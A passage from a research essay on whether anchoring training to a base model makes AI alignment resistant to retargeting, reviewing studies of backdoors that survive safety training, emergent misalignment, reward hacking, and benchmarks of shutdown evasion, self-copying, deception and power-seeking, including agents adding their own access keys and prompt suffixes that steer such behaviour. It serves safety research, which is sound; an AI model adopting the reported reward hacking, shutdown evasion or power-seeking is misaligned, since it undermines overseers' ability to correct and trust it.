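Their theorem treats a language model as a program for compressing text. Let D₁ be a large pretraining dataset, D₂ a much smaller alignment dataset, and D₃ some new data, smaller still. As D₃ grows, the model fits both older datasets less well, and the fit to each one worsens at a rate inversely proportional to its size. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker one further:

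$$|D_1|\,\Delta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{model}\,\|\,D_1) \;\approx\; |D_2|\,\Delta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{model}\,\|\,D_2).$$

If the pretraining data are 1,000 times as large as the alignment data, new training that moves the model 0.0001 nats further from the pretraining data moves it about 0.1 nats further from the alignment data. This relation holds only up to a constant factor. The theorem assumes that the model compresses all three datasets together, so it doesn't account for the order in which training uses them. The result makes the fragility of alignment plausible, but the experiments are better evidence for what happens in real fine-tuning.

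In one experiment, Ji and colleagues saved three successive versions of a model during fine-tuning, then trained later versions on the answers of earlier ones and vice versa. Training later versions on earlier answers gave the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three Llama models and three datasets, although some differences were tiny (0.1719 versus 0.1721 for one pair of versions).

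In another experiment, they fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of unsafe ones. The models with the most safe training started out safest, but their safety then fell fastest, dropping below that of the other models before levelling off. Positive and negative film reviews produced the same pattern. The initial drop was steeper in larger models, across a range of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and in models with more pretraining.

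However, earlier fine-tuning does affect how a model responds to later training. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) derives a formula for how alignment changes during fine-tuning, and predicts that a model that has lost its alignment will regain it faster than it first learned it. Its experiments on safety, emergent misalignment and sentiment support this prediction. This makes alignment easier to restore, but it doesn't stop further training from removing it again.

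If pretraining has the stronger influence, developers could try to instil good dispositions at that stage. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compares models whose pretraining data contained different amounts of text about well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems. All of them then went through the same post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on extra examples of good behaviour chose misaligned answers 9% of the time, compared with 34% for a model pretrained on unfiltered data.

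This resembles a fixed aim more than missing knowledge does. But the post-training was meant to make all the models better behaved, so the experiment doesn't show that the good disposition would survive training towards a bad objective. The effect of pretraining also wasn't simple, since a model pretrained on extra text about *misaligned* AI systems ended up better behaved than the unfiltered one too.

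### Locking in a mistake

If nobody can retarget a model, nobody can correct a mistaken aim it learned in training. Fine-tuning changes the weights in response to data and rewards, and nothing in that calculation distinguishes a repair from sabotage. Resistance to retraining can also arise naturally, as when a fine-tuned model reverts toward its pretrained behavior and regains harmful habits that developers had trained away.

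Some bad behaviour already survives attempts to correct it. In 2024 experiments cited by Kaczér and colleagues, Hubinger and colleagues found that back-doors, hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off, could persist through several kinds of safety training. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites a similar result for emergent misalignment, where corrective fine-tuning worked in chat-like settings but did not carry over to others, so a developer who tested only conversations would have missed the remaining problem.

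Whether locking is worthwhile depends on how likely the original aim is to be wrong. Suppose training produces a mistaken aim 10% of the time, and developers would later find and fix four out of five of these mistakes. A perfectly locked model would have a mistaken aim 10% of the time, compared with 2% for an ordinary model that nobody retrains towards a bad aim. Locking therefore reduces the risk only if the chance of such retraining is above about 8%. The chance may well exceed 8% for a model that anyone can download, but it could be much lower for one that stays on its developer's servers.

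The objection is weaker when the model lacks knowledge, because developers who filtered too much out of the training data can train the model on the missing documents or include them in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could answer questions about biological threats when the relevant passage was in the prompt.

### Resistance that depends on who retrains

One reply to the objection is that a model could resist retraining by outsiders and still accept corrections from its developers. A company that keeps its weights private can already arrange this without changing the weights. It can require a KL penalty when customers fine-tune the model and omit the penalty from its own corrective training. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a similar approach to knowledge, in which a company gives a filtered model access to a database of sensitive material only when the model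 is working for trusted users. Both depend on the company controlling the servers, so they fail if someone steals the weights, and they don't protect against a mistake in the company's own objective.

Building the distinction into the weights would be much harder. The developers would need some advantage, such as a secret key, that let them correct the model quickly while the same number of training steps by anyone else achieved little. The experiments with TAR, data filtering and DETER measure how much retraining it takes to undo a protection. That amount would be the same for a developer and a thief with the same data and computers, so the experiments don't show such an advantage.

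With TAR, developers can keep a private copy of the untreated model. If they discover a mistaken aim, they can correct that copy, apply TAR again and release the result. This doesn't help with copies that other people have already downloaded. Filtering and DETER shape the weights throughout pretraining, so they leave no finished, untreated model to go back to.

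## What anchoring to a base model costs in capability

A company that makes its customers fine-tune under a KL penalty still has to give them a model that can learn. If the penalty blocks useful changes along with harmful ones, the company will have to weaken it until it protects very little. Measured results range from a complete failure to learn to better performance than unpenalized training. The result depends mainly on how far the useful behaviour is from what the base model already does, and on whether the reward is reliable.

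### Stability and learning in one test

Kaczér and colleagues measured stability and learning on the same models. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful work in one field, such as legal advice, medical advice or computer code. They then asked it general questions outside that field to measure emergent misalignment, and new questions within the field to test whether it had learned what the examples taught. Another language model graded the answers.

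The penalized training loss was the usual loss for imitating the examples plus λ times the KL divergence from the original model. Setting λ = 0.1 reduced misaligned answers to general questions after the legal training from 25.3% to 2.2%, and harmful answers to legal questions from 22.7% to 8.7%. The second drop matters for capability because harmful legal answers show how much the model learned from this training, and the KL penalty applies to harmful and useful lessons alike.

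The next table shows how the results changed with the weight. The legal results at 0.1 come from a second run, so they differ slightly from those above.

| Penalty weight λ | Legal training: misaligned general answers | Legal training: harmful legal answers | Medical training: misaligned general answers | Medical training: harmful medical answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3% | 22.7% | 19.8% | 51.7% |
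| 0.01 | 23.5% | 22.1% | 15.4% | 53.4% |
| 0.03 | 18.4% | 19.6% | 10.3% | 52.5% |
| 0.1 | 3.0% | 9.2% | 1.6% | 35.8% |
| 0.3 | 0.04% | 0.6% | 0% | 6.6% |
| 1.0 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0% | 0.8% |

For the legal data, no anchoring weight both removed most of the broad misalignment and kept most of the learning. For the medical data, a weight of 0.03 halved broad misalignment with no visible loss of learning. The same weight worked better for insecure code, cutting broad misalignment from 4.0% to 0.5% while insecure answers to coding questions fell only from 51.6% to 50.2%. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

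### Swapped operators and Faroese

Kaczér and colleagues invented an arithmetic in which the operators change meaning to test harmless but unfamiliar tasks. At the first altered level, + means multiply and × means add, so (4 + 2) × (4 ÷ 2) − 2 equals 8. Two further levels permute the operators in other ways.

After ordinary fine-tuning, the model scored 30% to 38% on the three altered levels. With a KL penalty of weight 0.1, it scored 0% to 1%, no better than before training. But on normal arithmetic, the penalized model scored 48.2%, versus 37.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. In these runs, the penalty prevented learning when the base model's existing behavior was wrong, although it helped when that behavior was right.

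The weight of the penalty doesn't fully explain the scores near zero. The exp(R/β) ceiling for bounded rewards doesn't apply to this kind of training, because the imitation loss grows without limit as the probability of the required symbol approaches zero. Suppose the base model gives that symbol a chance of one in a million. If the penalty and the loss both apply symbol by symbol, the best probability p minimizes

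$$-\ln p + 0.1\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{trained}\,\|\,\text{base}),$$

which gives about 69%. An answer needs several such symbols in a row, so a model at this optimum would still make many mistakes, but it would get some answers right. Training probably stopped well short of the optimum. The paper reports this task at only one penalty weight, so a lighter penalty or longer training might have produced a better result.

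The second unfamiliar task was answering questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The untrained model scored 0% by exact match. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 41.6%, and fine-tuning with the penalty raised it to 44.6%. The penalized result comes from a single run, but five runs of ordinary fine-tuning averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, so the penalty does not seem to have lowered the score.

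A developer therefore can't tell from a score of zero before training whether anchoring will greatly reduce capability. In the Faroese task, the answer is a phrase from a text in the prompt, and the base model may have given the right words a fair probability without producing them in exactly the expected form. But in the altered arithmetic task, the right answer contradicts something the model has learned thoroughly.

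### Adding selected data instead of a penalty

Kaczér and colleagues got a better trade-off by mixing a few ordinary, well-behaved examples into the customer's data. They took candidates from a general collection of instructions and answers, and scored each one by

$$s = \frac{L_{\text{misaligned}} - L_{\text{aligned}}}{L_{\text{aligned}} + \varepsilon}.$$

Here L is a model's average loss in predicting the answer, and ε is a small constant that stops very low losses from dominating the ranking. A high score means deliberately misaligned models predict the answer much worse than an aligned model does, so training on such examples should work against misalignment. The researchers removed refusals because including them made later answers less coherent.

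Adding 5% of selected data to the legal examples cut broad misalignment from 25.3% to 0.8%, while harmful legal answers fell only from 22.7% to 21.7%. On the altered arithmetic, the model scored between 32% and 39%, about as well as after ordinary fine-tuning. After legal training with this method, 15.0% of answers to general questions were incoherent, compared with 2.3% with the KL penalty.

Adding 5% was less effective with a 32-billion-parameter model. It reduced broad misalignment after medical training from 35.4% to 7.9%, while the KL penalty reduced it to 2.5%. Adding 50% reduced misalignment to 0.4%, and the rate of harmful medical answers stayed close to that of ordinary fine-tuning.

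Selected data reduces capability less than a KL penalty does, partly because it protects less. A KL penalty discourages every change in the model's answers to the training prompts, while selected data discourages only changes that conflict with the added examples. The protection does generalize somewhat, since examples selected using only models misaligned on medical, legal and security advice also prevented misalignment from insecure code. But nothing in the method limits what training on an arbitrary objective can do, so it only makes training harder to retarget towards the kinds of misbehaviour that the examples counteract.

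### Mathematics with checkable answers

A KL penalty has usually caused little loss of capability in reinforcement learning on mathematics. The first two rows of the next table come from *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026), the third from Kaczér and colleagues, and the last from *Self-Aligned Reward* (Han, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025).

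| Model and test | Before training | Trained without a penalty | Trained with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, school mathematics | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, school mathematics | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, school mathematics | 66.3% | 90.7% | 87.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, average of five mathematics tests | 41.5% | 54.0% | 53.4% |

The smallest model had to change most and lost the most capability, about eight points. Without a penalty, training multiplied its odds of a correct answer by about 35, compared with 4.5 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Some of the smallest model's gain probably came from learning the required answer format, but a penalty for departing from the base model applies to that change too.

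The small difference in the last row is only weak evidence that anchoring preserves capability, because Han and colleagues used a penalty weight of just 0.001. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and any other answer earns 0, training can make a correct response certain without the penalty exceeding the reward, even if the response's base probability is e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. A penalty this weak can stabilize training, but it doesn't meaningfully limit what a different objective could train the model to do.

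Stronger penalties reduce accuracy more. When Kaczér and colleagues raised the penalty weight from 0.1 to 0.3, accuracy fell from 87.7% to 78.3%. At a weight of 1.0 it was 61.3%, below the untrained model's 66.3%. These are averages over three runs, each tested on 100 problems. The three-point loss at a weight of 0.1 amounts to about three problems per run, but the 29-point loss at 1.0 is too large to dismiss as noise.

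Penalties that barely reduce performance also do the least to stabilize behaviour. A developer therefore can't expect the small performance loss measured with a weak penalty to come with the protection calculated for a strong one.

### When the reward is easy to fool

The comparison changes if the policy can exploit errors in its reward. Ackermann and colleagues repeated their school mathematics experiment with a small language model as the judge. The judge had the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5, but the policies learned to inflate their scores by adding extra brackets and formatting tags.

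The 1.5-billion-parameter model's true accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% without a KL penalty, but rose to 55.5% with one. Anchoring therefore made a difference of more than 50 points here, although it had lowered accuracy by half a point when a fixed rule checked the answers.

A penalty can also slow a collapse without preventing it. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for being confident in their own programs, without running any tests. In one experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy peaked at 15.2% and then fell to 9.3% after 200 steps, while its average response shrank from about 7,350 tokens to about 600. A KL penalty of weight 0.005 slowed the decline. Accuracy was still 13.0% at step 80, but responses had already shrunk to about 1,460 tokens.

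The same model stayed stable with no KL penalty when it was trained on real test results. This suggests that rewarding confidence caused the collapse, and that fixing the reward would help more than anchoring the policy.

Ackermann and colleagues propose another way to discourage reward hacking. They observe that hacks often sit on narrow peaks of the reward, where a slight change in the model's weights would lose much of the score. Their method, gradient regularization, steers training towards flatter regions by maximizing

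$$J(w) - \gamma\,\|\nabla J(w)\|^2,$$

where J(w) is the average reward of a model with weights w, and γ sets how strongly the method avoids steep regions. With the small judge, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 67.8% accuracy, 12 points more than with a KL penalty. It also did better than the KL penalty with rule-based rewards, reaching 56.2% with the smallest model and 75.7% with the 1.5-billion-parameter one.

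If good performance is the only aim, these results are a reason to replace the KL penalty with gradient regularization. But gradient regularization doesn't limit how far the policy can move from its base model, so it doesn't limit what training could do if someone swapped the objective. It could even lead the policy towards a hack if the mistaken reward formed a broad plateau instead of a narrow peak.

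### Why some laboratories dropped the penalty

Ackermann and colleagues report that the teams behind the open models GLM-4.5 and OLMo abandoned the KL penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, while the Kimi team kept it to stabilize training. DAPO, a widely copied training recipe published by ByteDance and Tsinghua University in 2025, also omits the penalty. Dymetman summarizes the argument for omitting it as a concern that it is unnecessarily conservative when a model must learn long chains of reasoning.

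That argument is strongest for mathematics and programming. Learning to reason at length is supposed to take a model far from its starting point, and a fixed scoring rule is harder to exploit than a learned judge. DeepSeek reported in late 2025 that it used different penalty strengths for different domains when training its V3.2 model, and that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics.

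ProRL, a training method that NVIDIA researchers published in 2025, keeps a KL penalty but periodically resets the reference model to a recent copy of the policy, as GARDO does for image generators. Ackermann and colleagues found that resets can do more than weaken the penalty, which is all they do in theory. When they trained a one-billion-parameter model to summarize posts, resets raised its win rate against reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no fixed penalty weight matched this. They attribute the gain to training settling into flatter regions between resets.

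So an anchor reduces capability partly through how it affects the course of training, and developers can avoid that part of the loss without weakening the penalty.

Developers make these decisions with performance and reward hacking in mind. They have the least reason to keep an anchor where the reward is most reliable, but a reliable reward doesn't make the training procedure harder to retarget. If someone replaces the reward for passing tests with a different one, an unanchored procedure will optimize for the new reward just as readily.

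### Does training sharpen old skills or create new ones?

How much a strong anchor would reduce capability depends on what RLVR teaches, which is disputed. One view is that it mostly makes a model more likely to give correct answers that the base model could already find occasionally, in which case anchoring should reduce capability only a little. Another is that it can produce skills that the base model lacked. If training does create new skills, the loss from anchoring should be large.

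Pure sharpening has an exact form. Let p be the probability that the base policy π₀ answers correctly. Dymetman calls the following policy the filtered model:

$$\pi_F(x) = \begin{cases}\pi_0(x)/p & \text{if } x \text{ is correct,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Sampling from the base model and discarding every wrong answer gives a filtered model. Of all policies that are always correct, this one is the closest to the base model, at a KL divergence of ln(1/p), where p is the base model's probability of answering correctly. The best policy under a KL penalty approaches the filtered model as the penalty weight goes to zero.

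Researchers look for sharpening by comparing success in one attempt with success in many. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. With 100 attempts at either problem, it has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once. If training makes the model always solve one problem and never the other, its average success rises from 5% to 50% in one attempt but falls from 99.4% to 50% in 100 attempts, because it can no longer solve the second problem.

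Dymetman cites several studies that found this pattern in RLVR, including one by Yue and colleagues (2025). In some cases, the trained model solved fewer problems than its base when both had many attempts. This suggests that much of the benefit of training came from concentrating on solutions the base model could already produce.

Jin and colleagues provide further evidence for sharpening. A reward for confidence contains no new information about which programs are correct, but Qwen3-4B solved 41.5% of the problems in one coding benchmark after training on its own confidence, compared with 34.6% after training on real test results. The two methods were almost equal on a newer set of problems. Training on test results worked clearly better for the 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter models, so self-confidence is not a general substitute for checking answers.

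ProRL, however, reports that after more than 2,000 training steps, a 1.5-billion-parameter model could solve some tasks that its base model had failed in every attempt. The paper argues that earlier studies stopped training too soon to see new skills emerge.

A finite number of attempts can't settle whether a skill is new, because a few hundred tries at a one-in-a-million success rate will almost always produce no successes. This uncertainty affects how much capability anchoring sacrifices less than one might expect, because such a rare skill needs a weaker penalty but not a negligible one. With a reward of 1 for success, raising a one-in-a-million success rate to 90% requires a penalty weight of about 0.062, compared with about 0.15 when the base model succeeds 1% of the time.

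Anchoring greatly limits capability when a skill takes many steps that are each unlikely under the base model. Suppose a solution needs 100 successive choices, and the base model makes each one correctly 1% of the time. A model that always produces that solution diverges from the base by about 460 nats. If success earns a reward of 1, the penalty exceeds the reward once the penalty weight is above about 1/460, or 0.002. The altered arithmetic may be a small example of such a skill, since every step can conflict with the base model's usual outputs.

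That arithmetic would have been hard to teach with reinforcement learning even without a KL penalty, because the untrained model scored 0% on two of the three altered levels and so would have produced almost no correct answers to reward. Fine-tuning worked because the training data contained the solutions. Reinforcement learning therefore can't teach many of the skills that a KL penalty penalizes most heavily, even when the penalty is removed, unless partial rewards or easier tasks lead towards them.

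Weakening the penalty to gain accuracy can also reduce the variety of answers. In an example from Dymetman, the base model gives five possible answers with probabilities of 10%, 22%, 18%, 25% and 25%, and only the first three are correct. The filtered model would give those three 20%, 44% and 36% of the time. Suppose the network can't represent this distribution, and training must settle on either a policy that is correct 93% of the time and keeps the three answers in these proportions, or one that is correct 98% of the time but gives the same answer 88% of the time. With a penalty weight below about 0.064, the repetitive policy scores better, even though the varied one is much closer to the filtered model.

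### Staying near the base without a penalty

An explicit anchor might reduce capability only a little if reinforcement learning stays close to the base model anyway, because the anchor would rarely have to constrain the policy. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal argue in *RL's Razor* (2025) that on-policy reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own current outputs, tends to find solutions with a small KL divergence from the base among the many that solve a new task, even without a penalty for diverging. They also found that a model's divergence from its base on the new task predicts how much it forgets of its earlier abilities.

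An idealized case shows why this might happen. If a model samples its own answers, keeps the correct ones and learns to reproduce their distribution exactly, it becomes, in a single step, the original model restricted to its correct answers. Fine-tuning on answers from another source can instead move it to a correct solution very different from anything it would have written.

The reward doesn't guarantee closeness to the base model. As Dymetman points out, a reward for correct answers gives the same score to every policy that is always correct, including one that always repeats the same correct answer. Any preference for nearby solutions has to come from the starting point and the way training proceeds. Studies of repeated attempts show that training can also reduce the variety of a model's answers in practice.

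Staying close to the base model also doesn't make training objective-stable. In the yes-or-no example that introduced KL divergence, two policies trained on opposite rewards were equally close to the base but far from each other. The tendency described in *RL's Razor* may preserve old abilities when the new task is harmless, but it doesn't stop a different objective from redirecting behaviour that the base model already shows fairly often.

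### Anchoring to human players

In some tasks, an anchor improves performance because people need to understand what the system is doing. Suppose two drivers meeting on a narrow road pass safely only if both keep right or both keep left. An agent that practises only against copies of itself can settle on either convention. If people keep right 95% of the time, an agent that settled on the left will pass them safely only 5% of the time, while one anchored to human driving will do so about 95% of the time.

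Diplomacy, a board game for seven players who compete but also need allies, has many such conventions. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play a version without conversation. The agents planned and learned through self-play, with a penalty for departing from a policy that imitated human players.

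In a 200-game Diplomacy tournament with 62 human participants, two of these anchored agents ranked first and third by Elo rating. They could play very well despite the anchoring, largely because a good move in Diplomacy depends on what the other players are likely to do. Anchoring doesn't have that advantage in a task such as proving a theorem, where an unusual solution works just as well as a familiar one.

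### Pessimistic reward models

If the main purpose of the anchor is to prevent reward hacking, making the reward more cautious can allow the policy to move further. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, train a scoring model to distrust the responses that it would itself select. In each round, a base policy writes several responses and the scoring model picks its favourite. Training then lowers the scores of these favourites relative to reference responses, while requiring the scoring model to keep predicting people's recorded preferences. The scoring model r minimizes

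$$\big(V_r(\pi_r) - V_r(\pi_{\text{ref}})\big) + c\,L(r).$$

V_r(π) is the average score r gives to policy π, and π_r is the policy that selects the responses r scores highest. L(r) measures how badly r predicts the recorded preferences, and c is the weight on L(r). Without the L(r) term, r could become so pessimistic that it gave low scores to good responses too.

On a Reddit summarization task, using the pessimistic scores to select responses raised the win rate against human-written summaries from 32.0% to 39.2%. Xu and colleagues then trained a policy on the pessimistic scores without any KL penalty. The policy moved far from the responses in the data and still performed about as well as, or better than, several methods that stay anchored. On a film-review task where the true reward was known, it did much better than those methods.

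These comparisons are between whole training methods, so they don't isolate the effect of removing the penalty. They do show that a large KL divergence need not mean poor performance. But the theoretical guarantee covers only policies whose responses the preference data represent well enough, so it excludes the unfamiliar behaviour that would be most worrying.

Pessimism also makes a scoring model harder to exploit without making the training procedure harder to retarget. If developers collected preferences for the opposite behaviour and trained a policy against a pessimistic scoring model built from them, without an anchor, nothing would keep the policy from learning that behaviour.

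## Does anchoring reduce option-seeking in language models?

The experiments on the drawbacks of anchoring measured accuracy and reward hacking but did not test whether an anchored model is less likely to avoid shutdown or gather resources. No published study appears to vary both anchor strength and the objective while measuring option-seeking, so the evidence is indirect.

### What InstrumentalEval measures

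Yufei He and colleagues introduced the InstrumentalEval benchmark in 2025 to test whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Instrumental goals, such as staying switched on, help with almost any other aim. The benchmark has 76 written scenarios in six groups: evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, strategically appearing aligned, and deception. The tested model responds to each scenario, and another model judges whether the response shows the relevant behaviour.

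In one scenario, the model is organizing a climate conference and learns that influential sceptics plan to attend. The prompt asks for its plan, including any steps people might not immediately notice. In another scenario, the model manages a team of three, one of whom has fallen ill. It must report the day's progress to a boss who may replace it if the project is late.

Some of these prompts strongly suggest a devious answer, so a high score may partly reflect a model's willingness to go along with a leading question. A written plan also doesn't show what the model would do with real tools, or what goal it is pursuing. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) classes InstrumentalEval as partly a test of what models can do and partly a test of what they tend to do.

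### OLMo 3 during its training

In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) ran the 76 scenarios on 16 saved versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model. Its developers fine-tuned it on example answers, then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer better answers to worse ones, and finally reinforcement learning. GPT-4o scored each response from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as showing the behaviour.

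| Version of the model | Responses flagged, out of 76 | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 19 | 25.0% | 16% to 36% |
| After DPO | 29 | 38.2% | 28% to 49% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 | 46.1% | 34% to 58% |
| Step 600 | 24 | 31.6% | 22% to 43% |
| Step 800 | 17 | 22.4% | 13% to 32% |
| Step 1,375 | 13 | 17.1% | 9% to 25% |
| Final version | 9 | 11.8% | 5% to 20% |

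The peak at step 200 may be noise, because GPT-4o flagged only 26 responses at step 175 and 29 at step 275. The later fall is much larger. Reinforcement learning started from the DPO version, so overall it reduced the flagged responses from 29 to 9. In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3, the number fell from 27 after supervised fine-tuning to 17 at the end, but Alparslan and colleagues didn't test the versions in between.

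Gemini 2.0 Flash also scored the same responses and agreed with GPT-4o 69% of the time on average. Agreement was 55% at step 200 and 88% for the final version. This rise probably isn't independent support for the trend, because the number of responses the two judges agreed on was close to the number GPT-4o left unflagged. Both numbers were 57 after supervised fine-tuning and 67 for the final version. After DPO and at steps 50 to 1,050, they were never more than three apart.

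This would happen if Gemini flagged almost nothing at any stage. The average gap between the judges' scores is also nearly equal to GPT-4o's average score, as it would be if Gemini's scores were close to zero. Agreement would then have risen only because GPT-4o flagged fewer responses, and the evidence for the fall would come from GPT-4o alone.

Another reason for doubt is that Alparslan and colleagues cut responses off at 1,024 tokens, while OLMo 3's reasoning models wrote more than 10,000 tokens on average during reinforcement learning. The scenarios may need less reasoning than mathematics does, but GPT-4o may still often have judged the opening of the model's reasoning instead of its conclusion. If so, a change in how the model starts to reason could have lowered the rate.

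### The penalty that wasn't there

Alparslan and colleagues suggest that constrained optimization explains the fall. They argue, plausibly, that a checker for mathematics or code gives a model little reason to acquire resources or avoid shutdown. They also argue that a reference policy limits how far the model can drift.

That doesn't fit the way OLMo 3 was trained. *Olmo 3* (2025), the model's technical report, lists "No KL loss" among the features of its reinforcement learning, which confirms what Ackermann and colleagues wrote about the model. The developers removed the penalty to allow less restricted updates, and they report that this didn't cause over-optimization or instability.

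As Alparslan and colleagues point out, DPO includes a form of KL regularization towards the model it starts from. But flagged responses became more common during DPO and less common during reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. We would expect the opposite if anchoring suppressed these responses, although the two stages also used different data.

The reinforcement learning did keep a technique called clipping, which discourages large changes to a token's probability in any single update but doesn't limit the total change over many updates. If each update could raise a token's probability by 20%, fifty updates could make a rare token about 9,100 times as likely.

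The rewards are another possible explanation. About a fifth of the prompts were general chat, which another language model scored, and more than a quarter tested whether the model followed precise instructions. The InstrumentalEval scenarios are more like these prompts than like mathematics problems. Between the DPO version and the final one, the model's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, rose from 75.9% to 88.2%, and its average on a set of safety tests rose from 67.7 to 70.7. A more obedient model might propose fewer devious plans. But the safety average had also risen slightly during DPO, when devious plans became more common. To isolate the effect of anchoring, someone would have to repeat the OLMo 3 run with a KL penalty and change nothing else.

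Reinforcement learning has not had the same effect on every model. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Perez and colleagues in which models expressed more desire to avoid shutdown after more training on human feedback. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tested saved versions from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The researchers fine-tuned these versions on synthetic documents that changed their beliefs about what the grader rewards, then observed whether each version did what the grader supposedly rewarded or what users and developers wanted. Later versions more often did what the grader supposedly rewarded.

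Siding with a grader isn't the same as option-seeking, and o3 and OLMo 3 differ in too many ways to attribute the contrast to any one cause. But the result shows another way to retarget a model. If a model does whatever it believes will be rewarded, someone can redirect it by changing that belief, even if the actual reward stays the same.

### Changing the answers with a prompt

Changing the prompt is even easier. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, added one of two short suffixes to the InstrumentalEval scenarios. One encouraged the model to finish its objective without interruption and keep control of the resources it needed. The other demanded transparency and forbade deception, resisting shutdown, self-copying and similar behaviour. The table shows how often the judge, GPT-5.2, found the behaviour in six versions of Qwen3.

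| Model | Suffix encouraging the behaviour | Suffix forbidding it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, base | 65.9% | 23.5% |
| 4 billion, instruction-tuned | 71.8% | 4.2% |
| 4 billion, reasoning | 81.7% | 9.9% |
| 30 billion, base | 60.0% | 25.4% |
| 30 billion, instruction-tuned | 81.7% | 2.8% |
| 30 billion, reasoning | 73.2% | 4.2% |

Refusals explain only a small part of the largest drop. The 30-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model refused 12.7% of the time with the encouraging suffix and 19.7% with the forbidding one. There was no test without a suffix, so it is unclear which suffix had more influence. The forbidding suffix also named many of the behaviours the judge looked for, which made them easy for a model to avoid.

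A KL penalty wouldn't prevent this kind of retargeting, because it compares the trained policy with the base policy *on the same prompt*. If the base model responds to the encouraging suffix with an option-seeking plan 82% of the time, a perfectly anchored copy does the same.

For the 30-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model, changing the suffix changed the odds of a flagged response by a factor of about 154. Under the exp(R/β) ceiling, with rewards between 0 and 1, training can change the odds of an answer that much only if β is below about 0.2. A developer could therefore set the penalty high enough to prevent a new reward from causing such a large change, but any user could still cause it by adding a few sentences to the prompt.

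The instruction-tuned models responded to the suffixes more strongly than the base models did. Anchoring later training to an instruction-tuned model would preserve this responsiveness. As Hoscilowicz points out, developers need the responsiveness to make a model stop or refuse, but other people can use it to make the model misbehave.

### Power in text games

Experiments with simpler agents have compared training for reward alone with training that also discourages harmful behaviour. MACHIAVELLI, a 2023 benchmark by Pan and colleagues, consists of 134 text games in which players choose what happens next. Each choice carries labels for deception, harm and gains in power. According to the survey *AI Deception* (2023), agents trained only for game reward were the best at reaching their goals and behaved unethically most often.

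In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) reran several kinds of agent on ten of the games. They measured power by adding up an agent's physical power, money, influence on others' well-being and social influence. The table gives points as a percentage of those available, and power relative to an agent that chooses at random.

| Agent | Points | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 12.0% | 100 |
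| Trained for game reward | 29.7% | 164 |
| Trained for reward with an "artificial conscience" | 27.7% | 106 |
| Trained for reward, then mixed equally with a harm classifier | 15.6% | 96 |
| LLaMA 2 7B, without game training | 12.8% | 101 |

The artificial conscience is a classifier applied to each possible action during training. If it predicts enough harm, the method subtracts a fixed amount from the action's estimated value. With ordinary reward training, the agent gained more power and more points than the random player. The conscience removed about 90% of that extra power and only 11% of the extra points. So most of the power the agent acquired in these games wasn't necessary for a good score.

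Mujtaba and colleagues' own method leaves the trained agent alone and adjusts its choices during play:

$$\pi(a) = (1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{reward}}(a) + \alpha\,\pi_{\text{classifier}}(a).$$

Because the classifier's preferences don't depend on the game's reward, training the agent for a different reward can change the probability of any action in a given situation by at most 1 − α, or 50 percentage points in an equal mixture. This makes each decision more objective-stable, but the agent lost about 80% of its extra points. The agent lost far fewer points with the conscience, perhaps because it could learn other ways to score while avoiding the penalized actions.

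Whoever controls the classifier can also reverse the protection. When Mujtaba and colleagues made it *favour* harmful actions, agents trained with a conscience showed more deception, killing and intended harm, close to the levels of agents trained for reward alone.

These results are evidence that training for reward can increase power-seeking and that shaping the policy can reduce it. They don't test anchoring to a base model, since the conscience penalizes particular actions instead of departures from earlier behaviour. Mujtaba and colleagues used each game's original reward, so they didn't measure how the agents would respond if the objective were swapped.

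### What agents do with real tools

Newer benchmarks give language models a working computer and record their actions. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) had seven leading models administer a Linux system over a total of 2,800 tasks. A model asked to secure remote logins might seek power by also adding its own key, which would let it return later. Corrected for the judge model's errors, the estimated rate of power-seeking was between zero and about 5% for each model. The judge detected power-seeking every time the prompts explicitly asked for it, so it could at least recognize clear cases.

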